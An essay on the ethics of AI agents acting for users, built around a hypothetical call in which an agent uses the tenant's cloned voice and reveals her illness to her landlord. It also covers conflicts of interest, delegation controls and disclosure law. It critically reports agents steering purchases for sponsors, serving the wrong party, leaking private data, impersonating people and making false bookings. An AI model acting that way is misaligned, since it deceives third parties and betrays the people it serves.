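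A ban on paid recommendations would not stop every way an agent can favour a sponsor. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an agent that does so only through the questions it asks. Suppose the sponsor's laptop has the best battery. The agent asks the user how much battery life matters, and she truthfully says it matters a lot. It never asks about weight, which she cares about more, and then recommends the sponsor's laptop because it best fits her answers. The test used synthetic shoppers, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) similarly warns that an accurate, balanced answer can still steer someone towards what an advertiser wants.

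An agent must also be loyal to the right person. In one trial in *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model had to advise whether to end a research programme. The chief executive's bonus depended on an operating income of $9.8 million, the projection was $30,000 short, and ending the programme would save $75,000. Models in such situations can openly offer the bonus as a business reason, when they should identify it as an interest to set aside. If the principal is the company, an agent that reasons like this serves the wrong party.

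Confidentiality has to protect the user from the provider as well as from strangers. Genasci Smith and colleagues would let companies use what an agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses. They compare a company that breaks this rule to a lawyer who trades shares on a client's information, which is a breach even if the client loses nothing.

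A rule that an assistant must never tell strangers about its user would be too simple. Gabriel and colleagues rely on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on the norms of the setting. An employee's medical history may go to doctors she has never met, but not to her co-workers. An assistant arranging a dinner would be oversharing if it revealed that the restaurant had to be near the sexual health clinic where the user's partner had an appointment. But it would be undersharing if the user collapsed and it withheld her medical history from the emergency services.

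When its instructions don't cover a situation, a loyal agent asks the person it acts for what to do. Vogel thinks permission to read an inbox should not automatically include permission to send email from it. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require consent before certain high-stakes actions, but not before every step.

Afterwards, the agent reports what it did. This matters because agents' mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light. EqualAI, the AI governance organisation that Vogel runs, had executives work through a simulated crisis in which the imaginary company's records were too thin to reconstruct what its agent had done.

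### Transferring authority, responsibility and accountability

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose ways to build some of these requirements into software. They focus mainly on agents that hand work to other agents. They argue that delegating means more than dividing up a task, because authority, responsibility and accountability have to pass along with the work.

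How much authority an agent should have depends partly on whether anyone can undo its actions. An email sent to an outsider can't be taken back, so sending one should require stricter controls than drafting one. An agent could have standing permissions for low-stakes, reversible tasks, but for sensitive ones it would receive permission only for the duration of the task, and sometimes only after a person had approved it. If it delegated part of its work, it would pass on only the access that part required. One proposed mechanism is a delegation capability token, a digital pass that might let its holder read a single project folder but not change its contents. If the agent began to behave suspiciously, the system would cancel its passes.

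A responsible agent has to notice when an order is doubtful. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate will carry out without thinking about them. For current AI systems, they say, this zone includes anything that does not trigger a safety filter. They want agents to stop and check when a request is technically allowed but ambiguous in context. The agent should not check too often, because a user who is constantly asked for approval will start to give it without reading the requests.

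Accountability would follow the chain of delegation. Suppose that Ana's assistant hired another company's calling service:

1. The assistant gives the service a pass to read her lease, but not her inbox.
2. The service phones the landlord and reports back, and the assistant checks the report and signs it.
3. If the service makes a mistake, the assistant's provider answers to Ana and then seeks compensation from the service.
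4. If the landlord asks for something outside the service's authority, the call reaches what Tomašev and colleagues call a liability firebreak. The agent must either accept full liability for whatever follows or stop and ask Ana for new authority.

They also warn against putting a person into the chain just to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Ana would be one if her app made her tap "approve" on a call she had no real way to control.

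Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of these designs, which also suit files and payments better than conversation. The framework would delegate only tasks whose results somebody can verify. It is easy to verify that the landlord agreed, but much harder to verify that the agent was tactful. A token can stop an agent from opening a folder, but it can't control what the agent says about Ana's illness after reading about it. The most reliable protection is to give the agent no access to the inbox during a call about rent.

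### The zealous negotiator

A perfectly loyal agent could harm other people. In *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Gabriel and one of his coauthors, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines a user asking for a table at a quiet restaurant on an anniversary. The assistant books it, then makes 50 more reservations under false names to keep the room empty. The user has a lovely evening, but the restaurant loses a night's income. Ana's agent could likewise serve her at the landlord's expense by inventing a second illness or threatening a bad review.

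Defenders of loyalty reply that loyalty to a client has always had limits. Lawyers must keep their clients' secrets and argue their case, but American professional rules forbid them to lie to the other side about a material fact. *AI Agents and the Law* proposes training agents to be loyal except when an action breaks the law. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* proposes, as a starting point, that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do. Gabriel tells Hendrix that the people on the receiving end may have claims of their own that limit what users can ask for.

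The reply deals with the false bookings and the invented illness, but it works less well for hard bargaining that is honest and legal. We tolerate partisan lawyers partly because the other side can hire one too and a judge may decide the case. The landlord has neither protection, and he does not know that he is dealing with an agent. Professional ethics therefore supports a partisan agent only if the other person at least knows that he is dealing with one.

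### Loyalty when someone else pays

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection in 2019, when others proposed making digital platforms fiduciaries for their users' information. According to Lange's summary, they were concerned that conflicts of interest are built into the platforms' business, that enforcement would be difficult at such a scale, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger measures. Amazon's shopping agent illustrates the first concern. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon gains by keeping shoppers in its app, and that users do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others.

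Lange answers by limiting the claim to assistants that people have come to rely on, and he regards it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. In his view, a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict, for instance by separating the staff who answer for engagement figures from those who design how the assistant responds. If that fails too, it must stop the activity. He admits that neutralising a conflict is harder here than in finance, because an adviser's commission is separate from her advice, while companies may optimise an assistant for the same engagement that earns them money. A subscription like Muse's does not remove the problem, since the company still profits from keeping the subscriber.

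Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that doctors and financial firms already have duties to patients and clients that sometimes override their duties to shareholders. They do not think disclosure is enough, because users cannot see the options an agent passed over. They also think private lawsuits would not be enough, because the breaches are invisible and each user loses little. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A bill by Senator Mark Warner, still a discussion draft when they wrote in August 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider in ways that harm the user.

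Another answer is to change who provides the agent. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* suggests that non-profit providers could distinguish themselves by resisting hidden kickbacks. Consumer Reports is itself a non-profit, so it has a stake in the idea. It is building prototypes with Stanford researchers, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026), part of the same initiative, presents a framework for testing whether agents behave loyally. Such tests could expose an agent that takes kickbacks, but passing them would not satisfy Lange, because a company can correct its agent's behaviour and keep the interest that distorted it.

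I find the objection strongest against free agents that live on advertising or sales commissions.

### The verdict on the landlord call

On this view, mentioning Ana's illness was the most serious wrong in the call, and Ana was the person wronged.

The agent had access to the tenant's medical news only because she had trusted it with her email, and it told her landlord, who decides whether she keeps her home. The norms that let doctors share medical news with each other do not extend to him.

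Loyalty to Ana involved more than getting her two more weeks, which the agent did by mentioning her illness. She has to deal with her landlord long after the call ends, and she may not want him to wonder whether she can keep paying the rent. Only she could weigh that against the extra time. If she had been about to lose the flat and nobody could reach her, not mentioning her illness might have been the worse mistake. For an ordinary late payment, the agent could have asked her beforehand whether it could mention her health. Failing that, it could have told the landlord it would call back when he hesitated.

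The provider's motives also matter. If it trained the agent to maximise successful calls in order to sell subscriptions, the agent may have disclosed the illness to raise the provider's success rate. Lange would see that as a conflict of interest, whatever the landlord answered. The provider also needs Ana's consent to train its models on a recording that contains her medical news.

Loyalty is a weaker explanation of what was wrong with the cloned voice. A loyal agent would have warned Ana that the landlord might discover the deception and blame her, but that warning would be for Ana's sake. The landlord's own complaint is covered only by the limits on loyalty, which forbid an agent to deceive others for its principal. Gabriel tells Hendrix that AI agents should always disclose what they are. By that rule, the call was wrong from its first sentence, even if Ana had approved every word.

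## The view that the person addressed has claims of their own

A duty of loyalty protects the landlord only where it limits what an agent may do for Ana. Some writers would start with the landlord instead. Ana chose the agent, accepted the provider's terms, can switch it off and gains if the call goes well, while the landlord only answered his phone. Ana can agree only for herself, so she cannot give up his claims.

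The lack of choice can't be the whole argument, because nobody chooses the secretary who rings them either. But someone who gets a call from a secretary knows roughly what they are dealing with and can ask her whether she really speaks for Ana. Her time also costs money, whereas an agent can ring forty landlords at once without taking up anyone's time but theirs.

### Four separate claims

People often group the recipient's claims under the word "transparency", but a call can satisfy some of them and not others. The recipient may claim:

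- to know that an AI is speaking
- to know whom it is speaking for
- to refuse to deal with it, and to reach a person instead
- not to be recorded or analysed without consent

Google's Call for Me can meet some claims of the person it calls without meeting others. Gemini introduces itself as an AI, but restaurant staff may have to work out from the phone number or the order who the customer is. It also announces that it is recording the call, but it doesn't ask permission. A cook can talk to the customer only if the customer takes over the call.

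The claims also protect different things. If the landlord knows he is talking to software, he can decide how much weight to give its tone, and if he knows whom it represents, he knows who has to keep its promises. He might be content to bargain with an agent but still object to it measuring his pauses.

The claim to refuse depends most on who the recipient is. A private person at home may refuse to talk to anyone, for any reason or none. A tax office has less of a claim to refuse, because the public has to deal with it and a citizen who sends an agent may have no easy alternative.

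### Counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to forbid making them or passing them along. He was comparing them to counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it and gives every other shopkeeper a reason to distrust good notes. Dennett thought the damage to human trust would be enormous even if people taught one another reliable ways to expose the fakes.

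Dennett also modelled his remedy on banknotes. Most of the world's currencies carry a pattern, the EURion constellation, that copying equipment can recognise. He wanted synthetic speech and video to carry a similar mark, and phones, computers and televisions to have software that would detect it and warn the user. He proposed "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled the marks, and wanted companies to be liable for any misuse of their products.

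Dennett called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", mainly because whoever controlled them could capture people's attention and persuade them to accept their own subjugation. That argument is about mass persuasion, and applying it to one tenant's phone call would be a stretch. The argument about trust fits the call much better. It also explains why the landlord has a complaint even if he loses nothing, just as a forger has done wrong even if the shopkeeper manages to spend the fake note. But it gives him no complaint against an agent that introduces itself as an AI, because that agent isn't posing as a person.

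Some readers of the Daily Nous post thought Dennett had undermined his own position, because he had long argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps predict what it will do. They asked why an AI that can be predicted this way should count as a counterfeit person. Others replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, and that whether an AI has beliefs is a separate question from whether it may pose as a human being. This reply seems right, since the landlord could grant that the agent in some sense wants two more weeks and still complain that it isn't Ana.

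### The expectations of honest conversation

In *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, the ethicist Heesen (2026) explains what is wrong with AI imitating humans without relying on the effects. She draws on discourse ethics, a school of moral philosophy that looks for norms in what people take for granted when they try to understand each other. In conversation, people expect to tell each other the truth, mean what they say and respect moral standards, and they expect this to be mutual. They come to expect the same of a system that sounds human.

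Heesen thinks an AI cannot meet these claims. To be truthful, a speaker has to mean what she says, but an AI calculates the most probable answer without distinguishing between thinking something, believing it and saying it. The company behind the AI may also have purposes that the listener can't see, such as prolonging the conversation to learn more about him.

Heesen was writing mainly about AI companions, whose users know what they installed. Her argument applies with more force to someone who doesn't know there is software on the line. One weakness, which she partly concedes, is that people often talk to each other for instrumental reasons too. A call-centre worker reading from a script may not mean any of it. And Ana sincerely means the request made in the landlord call, because she does want two more weeks.

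Nobody means what the agent's tone conveys. If the agent's voice catches when it mentions the illness, the landlord hears distress that no one is feeling at that moment. A letter from Ana's agent with the same content would not mislead him in this way.

Heesen also objects that copies of real people trade on those people's reputations, which can amount to fraud or identity theft. She cites a Danish bill that would give people copyright in their own bodies, voices and faces. Such a law would help Ana if a stranger cloned her voice, but it would not help the landlord, since Ana approved of the copy. Heesen herself recommends general standards for labelling AI in private as well as public communication, which would help him more.

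### What a voice adds

Someone who uses a chatbot has opened an app and typed the first message, but someone who answers a phone can judge who or what is calling only by the sound. An agent's email can carry a label that the reader can reread, whereas a spoken notice lasts a few seconds and a distracted listener can miss it.

A familiar voice also works as proof of identity. If the landlord got a text message that began "It's Ana", he might wonder whether it was a scam. When he hears Ana's voice, he checks her identity without thinking of it as a check, and a clone defeats that check. A copied face on a video call would do the same. Experiments can measure how often people recognize synthetic speech by ear, but the claim to be told does not depend on the results, because a lie is still a lie even if an attentive listener would have caught it.

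Finally, speech gives away more than writing does. The landlord can choose his words in an email and delete a sentence that makes him sound unsure, but he can't take back a pause on the phone.

### Agents that pass as their users online

The same problem arises on websites, where the recipients include large companies that can afford to address it. In *لا يجب أن يتقمص وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصياتنا*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column, Torres Vila (2026), chair of the Spanish bank BBVA, argues that AI agents should not impersonate us. Few companies have built a channel for their customers' agents, he writes, so the agents log in with the customers' passwords and act as if they were the customers. This exposes customers to stolen passwords and misbehaving agents, and companies to disputes with customers who disown what their agents did.

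He would give every agent its own identity. A bank would then know which agent it was dealing with, who was responsible for it, and what it was allowed to do. The customer would grant narrow permissions through the bank itself and could withdraw them at any time. An agent might be allowed to see balances and pay utility bills, for instance, but not to take out a loan. European payment rules already work this way in part. Firms that access customers' accounts or make payments for them must register and identify themselves to the bank, and the banking regulator made clear in 2019 that they may no longer log in as the customer.

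Torres Vila wants the EU to ban impersonation after a transition period and, in return, to require large companies to admit identified agents on fair terms. He would make customers liable for the permissions and instructions they gave, the agent's provider for anything beyond the instructions, and the bank or other service for anything beyond the permissions. He is not a neutral party, because his bank, BBVA, plans to offer its own agents and has joined an industry effort, led by Meta and the start-up Sierra, to write the standard. His proposal is still sensible, because it removes the main reason to conceal that an agent is acting for a customer.

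A group of other banks has taken a similar position in its published principles for purchases made through agents, quoted in Loosemore's *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?* (2026). The first principle is that everyone involved in a transaction should know that an AI agent is taking part and on whose behalf. CEPS's *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026) calls on the EU to build the necessary infrastructure, and card companies have started building their own. Visa's protocol lets a shop verify an agent by a cryptographic signature, according to American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*.

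Loosemore also ran a small test using a website he had built to tell people in Britain when to put their bins out. The site had two additional interfaces designed for software. At his request, an American friend asked Meta's Muse to find his brother's collection dates. Muse used the ordinary website as a person would and did not declare that it was an agent. This single test is weak evidence, and it harmed nobody, but Amazon publicly gave the same lack of disclosure as its reason for blocking Muse. Loosemore fears an arms race between agents that pretend to be people and services that try to keep them out.

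### Human callers behind Muse

People can also mistake a person for an AI. On September 22, 2026, Reuters reported that contractors had been placing some of the calls that users asked Meta's AI agent Muse to make. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, Meta had switched the option on for half of its employees as a test, and they could opt out. A spokesperson told Reuters that feedback had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that Meta would release the feature only "with the proper disclosures". The spokesperson did not specify who would receive them.

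Some internal posts were less positive. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes an employee's account of a tester who learned only after the call that a person had made it. The tester was worried about what they had shared, assuming only software would handle it. When Meta assured staff that the contractors had received a lot of training in keeping data safe, one employee replied that training is not a security mechanism.

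This was a trial inside one company, and Koebler could not establish how often a contractor took over, but it is still useful evidence about what people want to know. The demand for disclosure can't be dismissed as prejudice against machines, because the tester would have preferred the machine. People choose what to confide according to who they think is listening, and they can mistake a person for a machine or a machine for a person. The salon that takes the booking has the same interest in knowing, so if a caller has introduced itself as an AI and a contractor then takes over, the salon should be told too.

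### The rules in force in December 2026

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier. It postponed other parts of the Act but left most of Article 50 unchanged. The exception was the requirement that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry machine-readable marks. Systems already on the market before August had until December 2, which has now passed, to add them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

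The provider of an AI system must design it so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that make bookings or negotiate with other people, and add that such an agent must disclose the person it is acting for. This added disclosure matters a great deal to recipients, but it has a weaker legal basis, because Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

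For phone calls, the European Commission wants an AI agent to say explicitly at the start that it is an AI. A distinctive tone alone is not enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant", which could describe a person. The agent must also say this whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. A provider is not exempt merely because a human could step in. But the duty does not apply when a person does the talking with an AI's help, so Ana could read her agent's script aloud to the landlord without mentioning the AI.

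A private user has almost no duties under Article 50. The duties that don't fall on providers fall on "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Deployers must label deep fakes, but Ana would not have to label a clone of her voice, even though it would probably count as one. The landlord has to rely on the provider, which is bound whatever the call is about. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

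That arrangement protects the landlord's claim to know what he is talking to, but not his claim not to be analysed. Deployers must tell people when a system infers their emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the voice. Ana is not a deployer, so she does not have to tell him, and neither does the provider unless it counts as a deployer. It is also unclear whether a speech model that reacts to hesitation is an emotion recognition system, because the definition depends on the system's purpose. The Omnibus postponed the stricter rules for high-risk uses, which include emotion recognition, to December 2027. Article 50 does not give anyone a right to reach a person or to refuse to deal with an AI.

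In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids calls to mobile and home numbers in an artificial or prerecorded voice without the prior consent of the person called, apart from emergencies and some exemptions. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ban applies to "any person", so being a private individual does not exempt Ana from it when her agent makes the call. However, the FCC has long treated giving out a phone number as permission to call it, and the landlord presumably gave Ana his. Trial courts may also disagree with the FCC's reading of the Act, since the Supreme Court held in 2025 that they are not bound by it. The ban does not cover most calls to a restaurant's landline.

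FCC rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call. These rules date from the era of recorded messages, and the FCC did not propose requiring callers to disclose an AI voice until 2024. A clone of Ana's voice that opened with "It's Ana" would correctly name the person responsible but mislead the landlord into thinking Ana herself was speaking.

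California's bot law, in force since 2019, as enacted forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. The law applies to private individuals, but it doesn't cover the call to the landlord, because a phone call is not online and a request to pay the rent late neither promotes a sale nor influences a vote. California gives more support to the landlord's claim about recording, because everyone on a confidential call must consent to being recorded. Federal law requires the consent of only one party, who could be Ana.

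### Hang-ups and disabled callers

Businesses hung up on Muse during its trial, and an agent that announces itself will presumably lose more calls than one that doesn't. This is a nuisance for most users, but it may leave someone who cannot speak or hear on the phone unable to make the call at all.

Defenders of the recipient can accept that disclosure may lead some people to hang up on ordinary users, because the claim to refuse permits them to do so. If a call succeeds only because the recipient doesn't know something that would have made him hang up, its success is a poor argument for withholding that information.

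They can't say this so easily to a disabled caller, who has a claim not to be shut out. The relay services that deaf people have used for decades suggest an answer. American disability rules require businesses to respond to relay calls as they respond to any others, so callers don't need to hide that they are using a relay. A similar duty could cover disabled people's AI agents, giving them access in return for openness, much as Torres Vila proposes for websites. The duty would suit businesses better than private individuals. It would also suit agents that pass on their users' words better than agents that bargain for them, because relay operators don't negotiate for callers.

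Some disabled callers should not have to disclose anything. Suppose Ana had lost her speech and typed each sentence for a synthetic copy of her old voice to read out. The landlord would be right to think he was talking to Ana. The Commission's guidelines concern systems that take part in an exchange themselves, so software that only reads her words aloud probably falls outside them. In 2024 the FCC proposed exempting callers with speech or hearing disabilities from its consent rule when they use AI to speak on the phone.

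A related worry is that disclosure would reveal the disability. "I am an AI calling for Ana" reveals very little if many other people use agents too, but more if few do. The notice could also become so routine that people stop noticing it. The Commission warns of such "banner blindness", which is a reason to keep the notice to one sentence. Despite these replies, disclosure may still hurt Ana, because the landlord may give her less time to pay and think less of her for having sent an agent.

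### The verdict on the landlord call

The call wronged the landlord more than anyone, and it did so as soon as he recognised Ana's voice. He knew the request was hers, but he thought she was making it herself, so he never had the chance to ask to speak to her or to hang up on the software.

If the agent had said at the start that it was an AI calling for Ana, most of his complaint would disappear. The use of her cloned voice would still be a problem, and a bigger one than under the existing rules for representatives. The notice takes a few seconds, but the familiar voice lasts the whole call and encourages him to respond as he would to Ana. A neutral voice would have served her just as well, unless the clone was the only voice she had.

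The illness was Ana's secret, so he can't complain that he heard about it. He can complain that the agent analysed his voice to decide when to speak. Ana might have noticed the same pause and said the same thing, but people expect this of each other, and he could have listened for her pauses too. He didn't expect it of a machine, and he could have learned nothing from the machine's pauses. The agent should not have analysed his voice, or should at least have told him that it was doing so. The provider should not keep the recording unless he agreed to it, because Ana's permission covers only her medical news.

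Ana and the provider are both responsible for the landlord's false belief. The provider built an agent that could make such a call without disclosing that it was an AI, which in the European Union would breach Article 50 of the AI Act. Ana let the landlord think he was talking to her. The Act does not require her to label the clone, but she still owes him an explanation, and he could reasonably want one even if he would have given her the two weeks anyway.

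## The view that some communication should not be delegated

Suppose a friend of Ana's has just lost her father, and Ana's agent phones to offer condolences. It introduces itself as an AI calling for Ana, speaks in a neutral voice, repeats nothing private and says only what Ana would have said. The agent has represented Ana faithfully and been open with her friend, but the friend may well feel that she hasn't heard from Ana at all.

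Some writers conclude that in certain exchanges, part of what a person offers is that they speak for themselves, so an agent can't replace them, however loyal or eloquent it is. Because these writers don't object to agents that book tables, they need to explain which exchanges are different and why.

### Promises, apologies, condolences and declarations of love

All four are speech acts, things people do by saying something. *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) takes the idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who says "I promise to visit you" creates an obligation, but not if she mutters it in her sleep.

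Green and Michel argue that one speaker can perform some speech acts on behalf of another. A tax official who writes to demand an unpaid $198 does so on the state's behalf, and the demand counts because the state has already committed itself to collecting that tax. They think a sophisticated enough machine could do the same, and imagine a police robot that can fine a speeding driver or let him off with a warning. But they doubt the argument covers every speech act, and point to those that are sincere only if the speaker has a certain feeling.

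A promise is the easiest of the four to delegate. Liberman argues in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* that a promise to do something expresses the speaker's resolve to do it. If Ana has decided to pay on the fifteenth and tells her agent to say so, the resolve is hers and the agent only communicates it. Her landlord gets an obligation he can hold her to and a reason to trust her, the two features of promises that interest philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A few American states even let some couples marry with another person speaking the absent partner's vows.

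A promise made through an AI agent is flawed if the agent makes up the terms. If an agent writing to Ana's landlord offers a $50 late fee without asking her, Ana may have to pay it, but she never decided to. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that commitments in speech always hold between particular speakers. Here the agent made the offer, but only Ana can owe the landlord the money.

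*Chatbot Apologies* (Buccella, D'Cruz and Magnus, 2024) lists three functions of an apology (expressing remorse, taking responsibility and repairing trust) and argues that chatbots can perform none of them. The paper concerns chatbots that apologise for their own mistakes. An agent that apologises on someone's behalf conveys that person's remorse, so the argument shows only that the remorse has to come from that person.

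Bennett (2022), in *What Goes On When We Apologize?*, argues that people give and demand apologies because they believe an apology changes what the two parties have reason to do, including how the injured person should treat the wrongdoer. This helps explain why having an agent carry the apology may not be enough. An agent can deliver an admission of fault and an offer to pay for the damage, but this gives the injured person much less reason to think that Ana has faced what she did. If he asks whether she understands why he was angry, she isn't there to answer. Unlike Ana, a company that apologises through its chief executive has no way to speak for itself.

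When Ana sends condolences to a grieving friend, the message contains almost no information, since the friend could have guessed that Ana was sorry. It matters because Ana stopped what she was doing to think about her friend. A distant colleague who sends a printed card is only acknowledging the death, and an agent could do that just as well, but it could not take Ana's place in an hour-long phone call with the friend.

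A declaration of love reports a feeling and exposes the speaker to rejection. An agent could truthfully tell someone that Ana loves them, but Ana would not yet have told them herself. People who discuss AI-assisted romantic messages disagree about how much of the wording has to be the sender's. According to *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), many users think a message is sincere if the feeling is theirs, even if the wording is not. Others think sincerity lies in the work of finding the words. One Reddit commenter wrote scornfully of a man who "used the plagiarism machine to churn out fake love notes". These online arguments are weak evidence of how most couples feel.

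### Authentic conduct between partners

*Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* (Battisti, 2025) gives the most developed argument for a limit on delegation. In Battisti's example, Jamie and Kia are quarrelling by text message. Jamie pastes the messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies it generates and sends them to Kia. The replies are better than anything Jamie could have written, match what Jamie means, and end the quarrel.

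Battisti thinks Jamie has wronged Kia, but he rejects three obvious explanations for why. Jamie may have hidden the use of ChatGPT, but Kia could still be unhappy if Jamie had told her. Jamie made little effort, but nobody blames people who find it easy to apologise. Using ChatGPT can show a lack of commitment, but someone who is bad with words and looks for help may be more committed than someone who avoids every argument.

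He proposes instead that Jamie's messages lack second-person authenticity, which is authenticity as the other person in the relationship can assess it. It does not depend on a "true self", which Kia would have no way to inspect. It has two conditions:

- Jamie must perform the act, which includes going through the thinking and feeling that it takes.
- The act must fit the person Kia has come to know.

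A normally sober man who makes crude jokes when drunk is their author, but his partner may not recognise him in them, in which case he fails the second condition. The condition does allow people to change. A shy man who becomes more outgoing through acting classes remains recognisable, because his partner can follow the change or at least understand why he wanted it.

Only some of the duties partners owe each other have to meet this standard. Battisti would pay a gardener to mow the lawn if he did it badly himself, because it only matters that someone mows it. But if his partner's sister had died, he could not meet his duty to console his partner by paying a psychologist to do it, even though the psychologist would do it better. Seeking forgiveness is a duty of the same kind. Which duties can be delegated depends on what the partners reasonably expect of each other, so the answer may differ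 between couples.

Kia needs to find out whether her bond with Jamie is still intact, and she can't learn that from messages ChatGPT wrote. Battisti thinks this would be true even if Jamie had uploaded all their past conversations so that the model could write just like Jamie. The imitation might satisfy the second condition but not the first.

Battisti writes that Jamie has to "bear the cost of executing the apology", which sounds like the effort-based explanation he has just rejected. He can reply that a fluent person may apologise in a minute and still do it herself. But if Jamie lies awake for three nights over the quarrel and then asks ChatGPT for the wording, Jamie has done much of the thinking and feeling and lacks only the sentences. Battisti's argument is more convincing when Kia has reason to doubt Jamie's remorse.

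### Whose word is it?

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) makes an argument that applies to strangers as well as partners. It holds that readers care about the thinking behind a text, so two identical texts can deserve different responses. Someone who asserts something stakes some of her reputation on it. Others keep track of how reliable she is and can ask what she meant or how she knows. The essay argues that text from a language model has no such person behind it, and that anyone tempted to share such text should share the prompt instead.

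Some of the essay's reasons are now weaker. It objects that no mind behind the text will run experiments, gain new information or correct itself, but an agent that works in a loop can do all of this to some extent, and on the phone it can answer follow-up questions. The essay also argues that even if models had minds, their text would not be the testimony of the person who sent it, and better agents don't change that. If the landlord asks whether Ana has recovered, the agent might find the right answer in her email, but its reply still won't be her testimony.

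*Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position. It classes chatbots as "proto-assertors", which do something short of full assertion, and rejects the idea that they merely assert on someone else's behalf. If that is right, the landlord gets something from the agent's statement, but less than he would from Ana's.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, uses the work of Jürgen Habermas to explain what is missing. Habermas is the best-known philosopher of discourse ethics, on which Heesen also draws. He treats the expectations Heesen describes, of truth, sincerity and respect for moral standards, as claims that a speaker makes. These claims rest on the speaker's relations to the natural world, to the people she lives among, and to her own inner life. Monti argues that a language model has none of these relations. It also cannot question its own rules. If developers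 ban a word, for example, their chatbot can neither use the word nor contest the ban. Monti calls such systems "linguistic machines", which perform in conversation without being communicative agents.

Sincerity matters most in an apology, and people test it by comparing what a speaker does with what she says she feels. Monti objected in *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024) that language models have no actions to compare beyond their writing. AI agents, however, can now act on what they write. If a tenant's agent apologizes for late rent and says it will arrive on the fifteenth, the agent can make the transfer that day. But the agent's punctual transfer is poor evidence that the tenant was sorry to be late.

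Monti's practical conclusion in 2024 was more permissive than Battisti's. He thought people could act as "moral proxies" for text an AI had written, provided that they disclosed its origin and were ready to answer anyone who challenged it. He thought this would be especially valuable for people held back by a disability or a lack of rhetorical training. He was thinking of public debate, where an argument is no worse for having come from somebody else. His account therefore explains why someone has to take responsibility for an agent's words, but it doesn't show that she has to write them herself. For apologies and condolences, the case against delegation still depends on something like Battisti's argument.

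### Interviews about communicative surrogates

In *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026) interviewed academics during the early months of ChatGPT. They use "communicative surrogate" to mean an AI that takes over communicative work from a person, such as drafting, advising or explaining, often without a clear sign of when help becomes substitution.

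The academics worried less about whether ChatGPT was correct than about what kind of participant it had become. Because it was so easy to use, its use spread from one kind of communication to another, which made them uneasy and made it hard to say who was accountable. Seberger and colleagues identify four figures of surrogacy in these accounts and argue that communicative ethics is "downstream of ontology", meaning that ethical concern arises when it becomes unclear who or what is taking part. This would help explain why people who disagree about AI condolences often also disagree about whether the AI is more like a pen or a secretary.

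Interviews like these can reveal a worry but not how common it is. Academics write for a living, so they may be unusually sensitive about getting help with words, and some of their unease may have come from novelty. A larger problem is that they were using a text chatbot, and not everything they reported applies to agents that speak or act unseen.

Their uncertainty about what ChatGPT was probably does carry over to a voice agent that introduces itself. The person who answers the phone knows even less than they did, because he can't tell whether Ana wrote the script, is listening, or even knows about the call.

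The landlord, however, is sure he knows who is speaking, because the cloned voice has deceived him. If ethical concern arose only when it was unclear who was taking part, he would have nothing to be concerned about until he found out, yet the call wrongs him from the start. The thesis therefore explains when people begin to worry better than it explains what makes a call wrong.

The drift between kinds of communication is a greater problem with agents than with chatbots. The academics had to ask ChatGPT for each text and decide where to use it. In 2025 *The Intercepted Self* described assistants that still waited for a prompt, but predicted that they would get better at anticipating people's behaviour and acting for them. An agent with access to an inbox and a phone line can go from arranging a dinner to consoling a guest whose father has died, and its user may not notice that the conversation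 has changed.

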